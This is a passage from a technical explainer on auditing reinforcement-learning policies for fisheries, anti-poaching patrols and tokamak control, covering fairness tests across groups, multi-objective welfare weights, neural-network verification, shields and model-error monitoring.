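Chapman and colleagues treat making these choices as a form of power, adapting three categories from the theorist Steven Lukes. Decision-making power is the ability to make others comply, which a developer can exercise by writing a reward that favours one interest. Agenda-setting power is control over which rewards and environments anyone considers. World-making power is the ability to shape what people take for granted, through the states, actions and dynamics in the simulator.

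In the fishery example, the developer models a single stock and trains a policy to set the annual quota that maximises long-term yield. The developer could instead have modelled the stock as part of a larger ecosystem, or replaced the quota with closures that vary by place and season. Each version would produce a different policy and, once in use, a different fishery. The policy might also benefit one resource user at another's expense without the reward reflecting it.

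Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people already decide whose interests count in environmental policy, but argue that reinforcement learning shifts some of this power to developers, including private companies, whose policies are harder for outsiders to question. Their argument is conceptual, and reinforcement learning was still mostly a proposal in this field when they made it, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for bias than as evidence of harm. An auditor can ask the developer to retrain the policy with a different reward or a more detailed map of the fishery, then compare who gains under each version.

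### A test with two villages

A test for unequal burdens has four steps:

1. Name the groups before seeing any results, so that a chance difference doesn't decide which groups to compare.
2. Choose the measures, such as the average burden, the burden on the worst-off group and the way the burden builds up over several years.
3. Simulate matched scenarios, in which every group gets the same mix of good and bad years. Then repeat the simulation with the real differences between the groups.
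4. Report each difference with its uncertainty.

In an invented example, a harbour village fishes a ground 10 km from the survey station and an island village fishes one 90 km away. The law bans fishing on any ground that holds less than 200 tonnes of fish. The survey's typical error is 10% on the near ground and 30% on the far one, where it takes fewer hauls, but its estimates are right on average for both. The network receives each ground's estimated biomass and distance from the station, but no information about who fishes there.

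The network has learned to close the near ground below an estimated 233 tonnes and the far ground below 299, the thresholds calculated earlier for at most a 5% chance of an illegal opening. Suppose each ground holds 250, 350 or 450 tonnes, equally often:

| True stock (tonnes) | Near ground closed | Far ground closed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25% | 74% |
| 350 | under 0.1% | 31% |
| 450 | 0% | 13% |
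| **Average** | **8%** | **40%** |

The island village loses nearly five times as many seasons to closures, although its ground holds just as many fish. All of these closures are unnecessary, because both grounds always hold more than 200 tonnes.

The problem is visible in the worst-off village's figure of 40% but not in the 24% average over both villages. The burden of repeated closures is even more unequal, and it matters because a skipper with a boat loan might survive one closed season but not three in a row. If seasons are independent, the chance that any given three consecutive seasons are all closed is about 1 in 16 for the island and less than 1 in 1,000 for the harbour.

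With 300 independent simulated seasons, the difference of 31 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 25 to 38. With ten real seasons, the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 66, so a decade of closure records might not be enough to show that there is a difference. The simulated seasons are enough, but only if the simulation's figures for the survey errors are right.

The agency could respond in several ways:

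| Response | Near ground closed | Far ground closed | Chance of opening the far ground at just under 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy | 8% | 40% | 5% |
| Use 299 tonnes for both | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Use 233 tonnes for both | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| Survey the far ground equally well and use 233 for both | 8% | 8% | 5% |

Using 299 tonnes for both grounds nearly equalises the closures, but only by making the harbour village worse off. Using 233 tonnes for both helps the island but harms its fish stock. The last option helps the island without harming the harbour or the stock, but the agency has to pay for more survey hauls.

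### Why attributions miss the difference

If the policy closed the far ground, an attribution would divide the credit between estimated biomass and distance. The village would get no score because it isn't an input, and distance would look like a technical detail. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this "correlation laundering", in which an input that correlates with group membership gets the credit, so discrimination looks like the effect of a neutral factor.

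Removing the suspicious input may not help, because other inputs can carry the same information. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) left longitude and latitude out of a model of poaching risk, but noted that the distances to features such as rivers and villages could reveal them. People may also fail to recognise that one input is standing in for another. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), earlier studies found that explanations can help people correct a bias that depends directly on a characteristic such as gender, but little was known about cases where another input stands in for it.

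Querying the policy directly is more informative here. If the auditor enters an estimate of 260 tonnes with each distance in turn, the policy opens the near ground and closes the far one. To see that this is a difference between villages, the auditor also needs a list of who fishes where, which the network does not contain.

### Equal treatment, unequal results

Treating both villages the same each year doesn't guarantee similar results. Suppose the harbour has a quota of 200 tonnes and the island 100, and each needs 80 tonnes a year to keep its processing plant open. In a bad year, the policy cuts both quotas by 30%, to 140 and 70 tonnes. The island's plant closes and its boats are sold, so the village can't use its full quota when the fish return.

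Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that common fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to protect after a single round of feedback, even in cases where a decision-maker without the rule would have done no harm. Researchers on sequential decisions therefore often compare returns instead of single actions. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) requires the average cumulative reward to be equal for two groups, in some cases within a tolerance ε:

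|return of group A − return of group B| ≤ ε

For an audit, each group's return has to measure what that group receives, such as its income, and not the agency's total reward.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by simulating lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, in which the men started out wealthier. The learning algorithm took into account how people respond to its decisions.

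| What the reward counted | Final wealth gap | Lender's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval rates | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

Penalising the gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay soon led the policy to approve men and women almost equally. But men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person, so the wealth gap was almost as large as under a policy that ignored fairness. Penalising the wealth gap itself nearly closed it but reduced profit by about a third.

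The simulator assumes that groups with more wealth and more past approvals apply more often, so the experiment shows what this feedback would do but not how strong it is in reality. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. With the same wealth penalty, a standard algorithm overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Comparing group averages also has limits, since one policy that looked fairly equal on the wealth gap never gave a loan to about a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women.

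For a fishery, this means counting the people who have stopped applying for licences as well as those whose applications fail. To find the source of a gap in returns, the auditor can use a result from *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which traces the gap to differences in the groups' rewards, in the actions the policy takes for them, and in the states they end up in. The island could do worse because it loses more from a closed season, because the policy applies a stricter limit to its ground, or because its ground is more often depleted. Changing the limit addresses only the second cause.

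### When past patrols shape the data

Developers plan patrols in national parks using records from rangers who searched for snares on earlier patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* used such records from two parks in Uganda and one in Cambodia, with each park divided into one-kilometre squares. Rangers had patrolled the parks unevenly and had never visited many of the squares. Finding a snare proves that poaching took place, but a patrol that finds nothing may have missed a well-hidden snare.

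Suppose poachers set snares in each of two squares in half of all months, and rangers visit each square once a month. When there are snares, the rangers find them 60% of the time in the first square, which they search thoroughly, and 15% of the time in the second. The records will show poaching in 30% of months in the first square and 7.5% in the second. A planner that relies on these records will send more patrols to the first square, where they will find still more snares.

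Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, correct for this by modelling the presence of poaching separately from its detection. If r is the chance that poaching is taking place and p is the chance of detecting it on one visit, then

P(nothing found in J visits) = (1 − r) + r(1 − p)^J

In the example, after one visit that finds nothing, the chance that snares are present is 29% in the first square and still 46% in the second. The correction can't help with a square that nobody has visited, because J is then zero and the formula gives 1 whatever the value of r. The model has to estimate the risk there from the square's geography and from neighbouring squares.

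On average, this model ranked risky squares 7% to 10% better than the next best method in two Ugandan parks. But Kong and colleagues built their test areas around the squares with the most recorded poaching, so the result is weak evidence of how the model performs in neglected squares. An agency could check those by sending a fixed share of patrols to randomly chosen squares, though it would probably find fewer snares in the short run.

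Patrols also push poachers into neighbouring squares, so an auditor who looks only at patrolled squares may mistake displaced poaching for reduced poaching. *Position* (2026), which maps the effects of AI-supported anti-poaching work, warns that more surveillance and force can reduce nearby communities' trust and weaken their cooperation with conservation. An audit should therefore count the snares rangers remove and also compare how often they stop people from each village.

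### Species as groups

After the work in Cambodia, park managers and biologists pointed out that the patrol planner treated all snares alike. The places with the most snares were not always those with the most elephants, so patrols would mainly protect the more common muntjac and wild pigs. Xu, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Ranked Prioritization of Groups in Combinatorial Bandit Allocation*, measure how much each species gains from a patrol plan:

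benefit to a species = Σ (share of its animals in place i) × (chance of finding snares in place i)

Suppose 80% of the elephants live in the north of a park and 80% of the pigs in the south, and a plan gives rangers a 10% chance of finding snares in the north and 60% in the south. The benefit is 0.20 for elephants and 0.50 for pigs.

Their method adds a priority score to the reward, which rises when more threatened species benefit more than less threatened ones. It then maximises

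λ × snare detection + (1 − λ) × priority score

In simulations based on data from the Cambodian park, a planner that maximised detection alone did worse on priority than random patrols. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 nearly doubled the priority score and reduced detection by less than 10%.

### Learning with several objectives

This is a simple case of *multi-objective learning*, which keeps a separate return for each group or goal. Reward decomposition also reports separate returns, but multi-objective learning uses them to choose the policy. The developer still needs a way to rank the results. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini welfare function:

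welfare = w₁ × lowest return + w₂ × second lowest return + …

The weights decrease, so the worst-off group always counts most, whichever group that is. The function ranks policies by their total when the weights are nearly equal, and by the worst-off group alone when almost all the weight is on w₁.

Here are three invented policies for the two villages, with annual catches in tonnes:

| Policy | Harbour | Island | Total | 0.6 on the island, 0.4 on the harbour | 0.6 on the worse-off village | 0.55 on the worse-off village |
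|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | **140** | 64 | 64 | **67** |
| B | 65 | 65 | 130 | 65 | **65** | 65 |
| C | 30 | 105 | 135 | **75** | 60 | 64 |

Bold marks the best policy by each measure. Policy C scores best when the island gets a fixed extra weight, but it only reverses the inequality, while the equal policy B scores best when the worse-off village gets a weight of 0.6.

Siddique and colleagues tested their method on a simulated reserve with sea otters and the abalone they eat. Standard algorithms achieved a higher total density of animals, while versions trained on the welfare function balanced the two species better. A follow-up, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026), leaves a finished policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities while it runs. This also balanced the two species, and it could suit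 an agency that can't afford to retrain. An auditor would have to test the policy and the adjustment together.

Their harvesting task, with four crops, gave much weaker results. The adjustment lowered the overall index of inequality for all three algorithms, but the worst-off crop's average return was still at most 0.22, out of totals of 639 to 804. Of the three algorithms trained directly on the welfare function, two did no better. The third raised the worst-off crop's return to 52 but had the lowest total, 483. An auditor should therefore ask for the worst-off group's actual return, because the index can improve while that group still gets almost nothing.

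Even when the method works, it doesn't determine how much weight each group should get. In the village example, lowering the weight on the worse-off village from 0.6 to 0.55 changes the best policy from B to A, which takes 25 tonnes a year from the island. The fish data give no reason to prefer either weight. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* proposes multi-objective learning for handling conflicting goals, but says that defining the problem is still a social and normative matter.

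The welfare function involves political choices beyond the weights. It treats all groups as equals, which is debatable if one village has 50 residents and the other 500. With species, the developer also has to put otter and abalone densities on a common scale, and this scale determines which species counts as worse off. The patrol planner ranks species by extinction risk instead of treating them equally, but someone still has to choose λ.

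A developer can make the choice easier to dispute by training policies for a range of weights and showing the council what each group would receive under each policy. The developer should also report the weight at which the decision changes. In the example, B is better than A only if the worse-off village's weight is above about 0.58. Chapman and colleagues recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource and letting key stakeholders audit the algorithm. The developer should consult the island's fishers before training, while they can still object to the poor survey of the far ground as well as to the weights.

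## Proving that a policy keeps within limits

A council that has settled its weights and limits still needs to know whether the policy will keep within those limits in every situation. A proof can establish this because it also covers states that no simulation has visited, whereas each explanation describes only a single decision or a sample of decisions.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs 100 independent simulated episodes and the stock never collapses. If the true chance of collapse in an episode is p, the chance of 100 clean episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

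p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so at 95% confidence the collapse rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes. If the developer repairs the policy after a failure and reruns the same episodes with the same random shocks, a clean result is much weaker evidence, because the repair may fit only those shocks.

However many episodes the developer runs, the bound applies only to the simulated world.

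### Passing ranges through a network

To prove that a policy follows a rule about its actions, a tool passes a whole range of inputs through the network's layers at once and calculates the possible outputs.

Here is an invented network with two hidden units. It receives the estimated biomass b in hundreds of tonnes and the mean fish weight w in kilograms, and sets the catch in hundreds of tonnes:

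h₁ = ReLU(b + 2w − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(2w − 0.5)

catch = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 2)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rule to prove is that the catch is zero for every b from 0 to 2 and every w from 0 to 1. This holds if h₁ − h₂ − 2 is never positive.

Over the whole range, h₁ is at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and h₂ is at least 0, so h₁ − h₂ − 2 is at most 1. This proves nothing, because the bound is above zero. It is also too pessimistic, since h₁ reaches 3 only when the fish are heavy and h₂ is 0 only when they are light. Splitting the range of weights removes some of these impossible combinations:

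| Mean weight (kg) | h₁ at most | h₂ at least | h₁ − h₂ − 2 at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows together cover all weights, and none allows a positive value, so the rule holds for every reading in the range.

Modern tools need fewer splits because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a widely used method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is never above 0.75(z + 1). It is also never below αz, for any α between 0 and 1 that the tool chooses. With α = 0.75,

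h₁ ≤ 0.75(b + 2w)

h₂ ≥ 0.75(2w − 0.5)

h₁ − h₂ − 2 ≤ 0.75b − 1.625

The weight cancels out, and for b up to 2 the bound is at most −0.125. This proves the rule in one pass.

The alpha-beta-CROWN tool first searches for a counterexample, then tries the straight-line bounds. It then splits the inputs into smaller boxes and checks tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. It either reports that the rule holds or gives an input that breaks it. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which an auditor should not treat as close to a pass.

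A rule is easier to prove when the policy satisfies it with some margin. The invented network doesn't open the fishery until the estimate passes 250 tonnes. If it opened the fishery just above the 200-tonne limit, the tool would need much tighter bounds there.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers built it around a large lookup table. To save memory and lookup time, they trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, according to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). Each network receives the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

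*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for networks of this kind and applied it to ACAS Xu. Its ten rules have been a common benchmark since. Under one rule, a network must never rank "clear of conflict" last when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this rule.

A solver normally stops at the first counterexample, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* describes a way to bound the share of inputs that break a rule. For one of the networks, that share is at least 2.35% of possible inputs, but the fault could be more or less common in real flights.

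All ten are action rules. Proving them would not show that two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move.

### What current tools can handle

The early ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 contest in which three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

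| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | A stated set of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Power-flow prediction | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | Changes around one known load | 68 of 69 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Small changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 |

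The largest network in the table is thousands of times bigger than the ACAS Xu networks, but the questions about it cover only images close to particular photographs. The second row is more relevant to an auditor who wants a guarantee for every possible state, and the systems there have at most six variables. Some image classifiers also remain hard to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 questions that the organisers chose to span a range of difficulty.

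The three-species fishery network has only three inputs and 4,546 parameters, so these tools should be able to prove or disprove that it follows a closure rule. For the single-species network, they would probably return a counterexample, one of the very low stock sizes at which it fishes heavily. The plot that revealed those stock sizes tested only 101 points, whereas a verifier would also check the stock sizes between them.

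Some useful rules compare a policy's outputs for two readings, such as a rule that the quota must never fall when biomass rises. The contest's new rule format can express these. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions in the "monotonic ACAS Xu" set. The walleye network that fished less as biomass rose would also fail such a test.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. On one set of 200 image questions, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, so incorrect proofs there might go undetected. ACT gave ten incorrect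 answers elsewhere in the contest.

An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check, so it is worth repeating the verification with a second, independently written tool. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. A result very close to a limit can therefore depend on the software that runs the network. The auditor can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule, for example that the fishery stays closed up to 201 tonnes.

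### Following the stock through time

To check an outcome rule, the tool has to follow a loop in which the policy sets a catch, the remaining fish grow, and the policy sets the next catch based on the new stock. Li and colleagues combine the policy and the model of the system into one function, so the same bounding methods apply. *Reachability analysis* passes a range of states through this function to find a range that contains every possible next state, then repeats the step from that new range.

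In the invented fishery with a growth rate of 0.5, the earlier policy catches a quarter of the stock, or nothing if the stock is below 200 tonnes. If the stock starts anywhere from 200 to 1,000 tonnes, between 150 and 750 tonnes remain after fishing, and they grow to between 214 and 844 tonnes. This range lies inside the starting range, so the same calculation applies to every later year. Calculating a single year therefore proves that the stock will never be below 200 tonnes at the start of any year, which no finite simulation could prove.

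With a growth rate of 0.3, the lower end of the range falls to 188 tonnes and the proof fails, correctly, because the policy does eventually take the stock below 200 tonnes at this rate. The proof works for growth rates above about 0.39.

A proof can also fail when the rule is true. If a tool treated the stock (200 to 1,000 tonnes) and the catch (50 to 250) as unrelated, it would calculate that between −50 and 950 tonnes remain after fishing. Errors like this build up over many steps until the range is too wide to be useful.

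A *Lyapunov function* shows where a system settles. It is a score V that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(state)

for some κ between 0 and 1. In the example, the stock settles at about 444 tonnes, and V can be its distance from that figure. For every stock between 200 and 1,000 tonnes, the distance shrinks by at least 5.6% a year.

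A *barrier function* shows only that the system stays safe. It is a margin h that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For a system that moves in yearly steps, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(state)

with α between 0 and 1. Here h can be the stock minus 200 tonnes, and α = 0.2 works, so the stock never loses more than a fifth of its margin in a year.

Such functions are much harder to find for more complicated systems. Developers often train a second network to serve as V or h, then use a verifier to check the condition over the whole region. The training doesn't have to guarantee a valid function, because a bad candidate will fail the check. The 12 safety certificates in the competition are of this kind, and half were valid.

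### Computing the chance of a collapse

These methods work only if there is a limit on how bad a year can be. If a disaster of any size is possible, however unlikely, no range of stocks is completely safe, and the auditor has to compute the probability of staying within the range instead. *Probabilistic model checking* computes this probability exactly for a model with a finite number of states.

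In this invented model, the stock is healthy, low, very low or collapsed:

| Stock | Action | Healthy next year | Low | Very low | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Fish | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | Close | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | Fish | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Low | Close | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Very low | Fish | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Very low | Close | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

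Suppose the policy closes the fishery only when the stock is very low. Let risk(s, n) be the chance of a collapse within n years from state s. It equals 1 if the stock has already collapsed and 0 for the other states when n = 0. Otherwise,

risk(s, n) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × risk(s′, n − 1)

where the sum runs over next year's possible states s′. Starting from a low stock, the two-year risk is the 30% chance of becoming very low times the 20% chance of then collapsing, or 6%. Repeating the calculation gives:

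| Starting stock | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Low | 0% | 6% | 10% | 23% |
| Very low | 20% | 24% | 28% | 41% |

Unlike estimates from simulated episodes, these figures have no sampling error, though they are only as good as the percentages in the model.

The time needed to check a policy rises steeply with the number of variables. If the analyst divides each variable's range into ten intervals, a system with four variables has 10,000 cells and one with 20 has 10²⁰. At a million cells a second, checking them all would take a hundredth of a second for the first system and about three million years for the second. Tools that split ranges only where necessary can be much faster, but their running time can also grow exponentially.

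In the walleye fishery, an action rule should be easy to prove, because the proof has to cover at most two readings. But an exhaustive proof about collapse would have to cover 10²⁰ cells, because the model has 20 age classes. An analyst could combine the age classes into three or four groups, but would then have to show that the simplified model doesn't understate the risk.

### What the proofs about decision trees covered

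Bastani and colleagues proved outcome rules for trees that they had distilled with VIPER. In their toy version of Pong, the rule is that the paddle never misses. The game has five variables: the ball's position and velocity in two directions and the paddle's position. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If it does so from every starting point in the upper half, it will keep returning and the game will never end.

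The 31-node tree played perfectly in testing, but a solver then found the failure described earlier, in which the paddle moves back and forth and misses a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found two fixes, adding a question to the tree and lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so it is a real repair only if someone can build the longer paddle. Similarly, a more accurate survey could make a harvest rule provable, but the agency would have to pay for that survey rather than assume it.

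The proof for the pole on a cart is narrower. It shows that the pole stays up for the first ten steps if all four of the system's variables start within 0.05 of zero, whereas test episodes lasted 200 steps. If the simulator used the common step of 0.02 seconds, the proof covers a fifth of a second. The solver took 1.5 seconds to complete it. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the cart's motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

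The tree and the network both earned perfect scores by keeping the pole from falling, but neither was stable, because neither brought it to rest at the target. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to distil another tree from a classical controller, and their proof covered only states within 0.03 of the target.

Decision trees were much faster to verify than neural networks at the time. For five states in the full Pong game, the researchers measured how far the inputs could change before the action did. This took under three seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a neural network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The gap is probably smaller with current tools.

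### Shields

A *shield* checks each action before it is carried out and blocks those that are too risky, so there is no need to prove anything about the network. The xSRL shield described earlier relies on learned risk estimates, whereas the shields here compute the risk from a model.

The calculation is the same as for the chance of a collapse, except that it considers each available action and assumes that the safest actions follow. In the invented fishery, with a limit of 5% over two years, it gives:

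| Stock | Risk if fished now | Risk if closed now | Category | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0% | 0% | Safe | Either action |
| Low | 6% | 0% | Critical | Closing only |
| Very low | 56% | 24% | Dangerous | Closing, as the lesser risk |

With this shield, a fishery that starts healthy or low never collapses in the model, whatever the network recommends. If the network fishes whenever it can, the shield closes the fishery about one year in eight. The agency can also retrain the network without recomputing the shield.

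The limit applies to each decision, so the risks can add up. If the agency raised the limit to 10%, the shield would allow fishing at a low stock every year, because the two-year risk is only 6%. If the stock started low, a network that always fished at a low stock would have a 23% chance of causing a collapse within ten years. An auditor should therefore compute the long-run risk of the network and shield together.

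The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. If a survey records a low stock as healthy, the shield will allow fishing. Researchers have designed shields for partly observed systems, but these also need a model of the observation errors.

Most shields are large tables of allowed actions, which are as hard to read as a neural network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) uses small decision trees to explain them. The top-level tree sorts states into four categories: safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe (the violation has already happened). A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in a critical or dangerous state. For a blocked action, the method also lists the most likely routes to failure, adding routes until their combined probability exceeds the limit.

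Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The first was the frozen-lake task described earlier, on grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. In one example, the shield blocks a move north because it has at least an 8% chance of leading to a hole, above the limit of 7.5%. In the other two environments, a car has to avoid collisions on a highway and an aircraft has to stay near the centre line of a taxiway, with no risk allowed.

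| Environment | Size of shield table | One tree for everything | Top-level tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
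| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Tree sizes are in nodes. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most in the largest case, where a user reads at most about 100 nodes instead of 555, and helps little where a single tree was already small. The top-level trees classify every state in the model correctly, so they avoid the fidelity problem of trees that imitate a network. Their small size depends partly on inputs the researchers chose, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

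The trees explain only the shield. An agency could use them to give its reason for closing a fishery, but not to explain why the network chose 400 tonnes when the shield would also have allowed 350.

### When the model is wrong

A proof that a policy keeps within limits may not hold in practice if the model it assumes is wrong. For example, a proof that assumes a growth rate of 0.5 does not guarantee that the stock will stay above 200 tonnes if the true rate is 0.3. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists building correct and useful models of the learning environment as an open challenge, and reliable models are especially scarce for ecosystems. Simulated tests have the same weakness because they use the same kind of model, but people may trust a proof more and so check its assumptions less.

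One reply is to prove the rule for many models at once. For the policy that catches a quarter of the estimated stock, the range from 200 to 1,000 tonnes remains safe for any growth rate from 0.45 to 0.60 and any survey error up to 10%, even if both change every year in the worst possible way. Li and colleagues give a similar condition for a Lyapunov function V. If shocks add at most v to V in each step and the policy reduces V by at least a fraction κ, then once V is below v/κ it can't rise above that level. In the fishery with a growth rate of 0.5, a stock that starts within 10/0.056, or about 178 tonnes, of its resting point stays within that distance despite shocks of up to 10 tonnes a year.

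Wider ranges make the guarantee harder to obtain, and the true values can still fall outside them. A survey with a typical error of 10% overestimates the stock by more than that in about one year in six, and the proof doesn't cover those years. A failed proof can still be useful. If the rule holds only for growth rates above 0.39, the agency knows that its biologists have to measure the growth rate.

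The agency can also monitor the proof's assumptions while the policy is in use. Suppose the stock is 400 tonnes and the true growth rate is 0.3, although the proof assumed at least 0.45. After a year, the stock is 363 tonnes and the model's lowest forecast is 395. A survey with a 10% error could easily miss that difference. By the fourth year, the stock is 26% below the lowest forecast, and the survey will probably detect the shortfall. The stock doesn't fall below 200 tonnes until the ninth year, so the agency has time to act, though it might not if the stock declined faster.

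An alarm is useful only if the agency has decided in advance how to respond. A fallback rule, such as closing the fishery, takes over when the monitor detects that the model no longer fits. The fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed. Closure meets this requirement in the invented fishery because an unfished stock below 1,000 tonnes grows at any positive growth rate, but the fleet loses catch with every false alarm.

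A proof that covers a wider range of growth rates still doesn't account for anything the model leaves out, such as the predators of a fish stock. A monitor that tracks only the stock's biomass can also miss a decline in those predators.

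## How fusion, power-grid, aviation and medical projects checked their policies

Developers who have let a learned policy run real equipment have mostly justified doing so with trials, limits on what the policy could do, and a conventional controller as backup. They relied little on proofs and usually explained the policy only afterwards, if at all.

### Magnetic control of a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but any drift up or down accelerates. If the controller fails to hold the plasma in place, it can collapse suddenly and damage the machine, which is called a *disruption*.

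Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network takes measurements from 34 wire loops and 38 magnetic probes, along with the currents in 19 coils, and sets the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second. It has 266,280 parameters and must make each decision within 50 microseconds. Nobody could read an explanation at that speed, so explanations could help only before or after an experiment.

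Conventional systems first estimate the plasma's shape from the sensors and then correct that shape, so an engineer can check whether a bad command came from a bad estimate. The TCV network converts sensor readings directly to voltages, which leaves engineers no estimate to check.

Much of the case for the policy came from how Degrave and colleagues trained it. Their simulator solves the standard equations for the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic force. They varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and electrical resistance over ranges taken from past experiments, without giving the network the values, and added realistic delays and noise. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. They used the same kind of penalty to keep the policy out of conditions they knew the simulator represented poorly, which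 was sensible because a high score there would mean little. A penalty in training discourages a policy from breaking a limit but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

The policy then ran on the machine with no further tuning. In the main test, which lasted about a second, the typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, within the goals of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes. The shape error is approximate because it was calculated with software that matches camera images only to within about 1 cm. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

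Degrave and colleagues report no explanation method, but they describe some behaviour that makes sense to a physicist. For example, when the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy chose a less stretched plasma, which removed the vertical instability. They state that the policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. A conventional controller started each experiment before handing over to the policy. For tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions, they advise having a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-off.

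### Later tests on tokamaks

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues made this method more accurate and faster to train, and tested it again on TCV. Other groups applied the approach to different machines.

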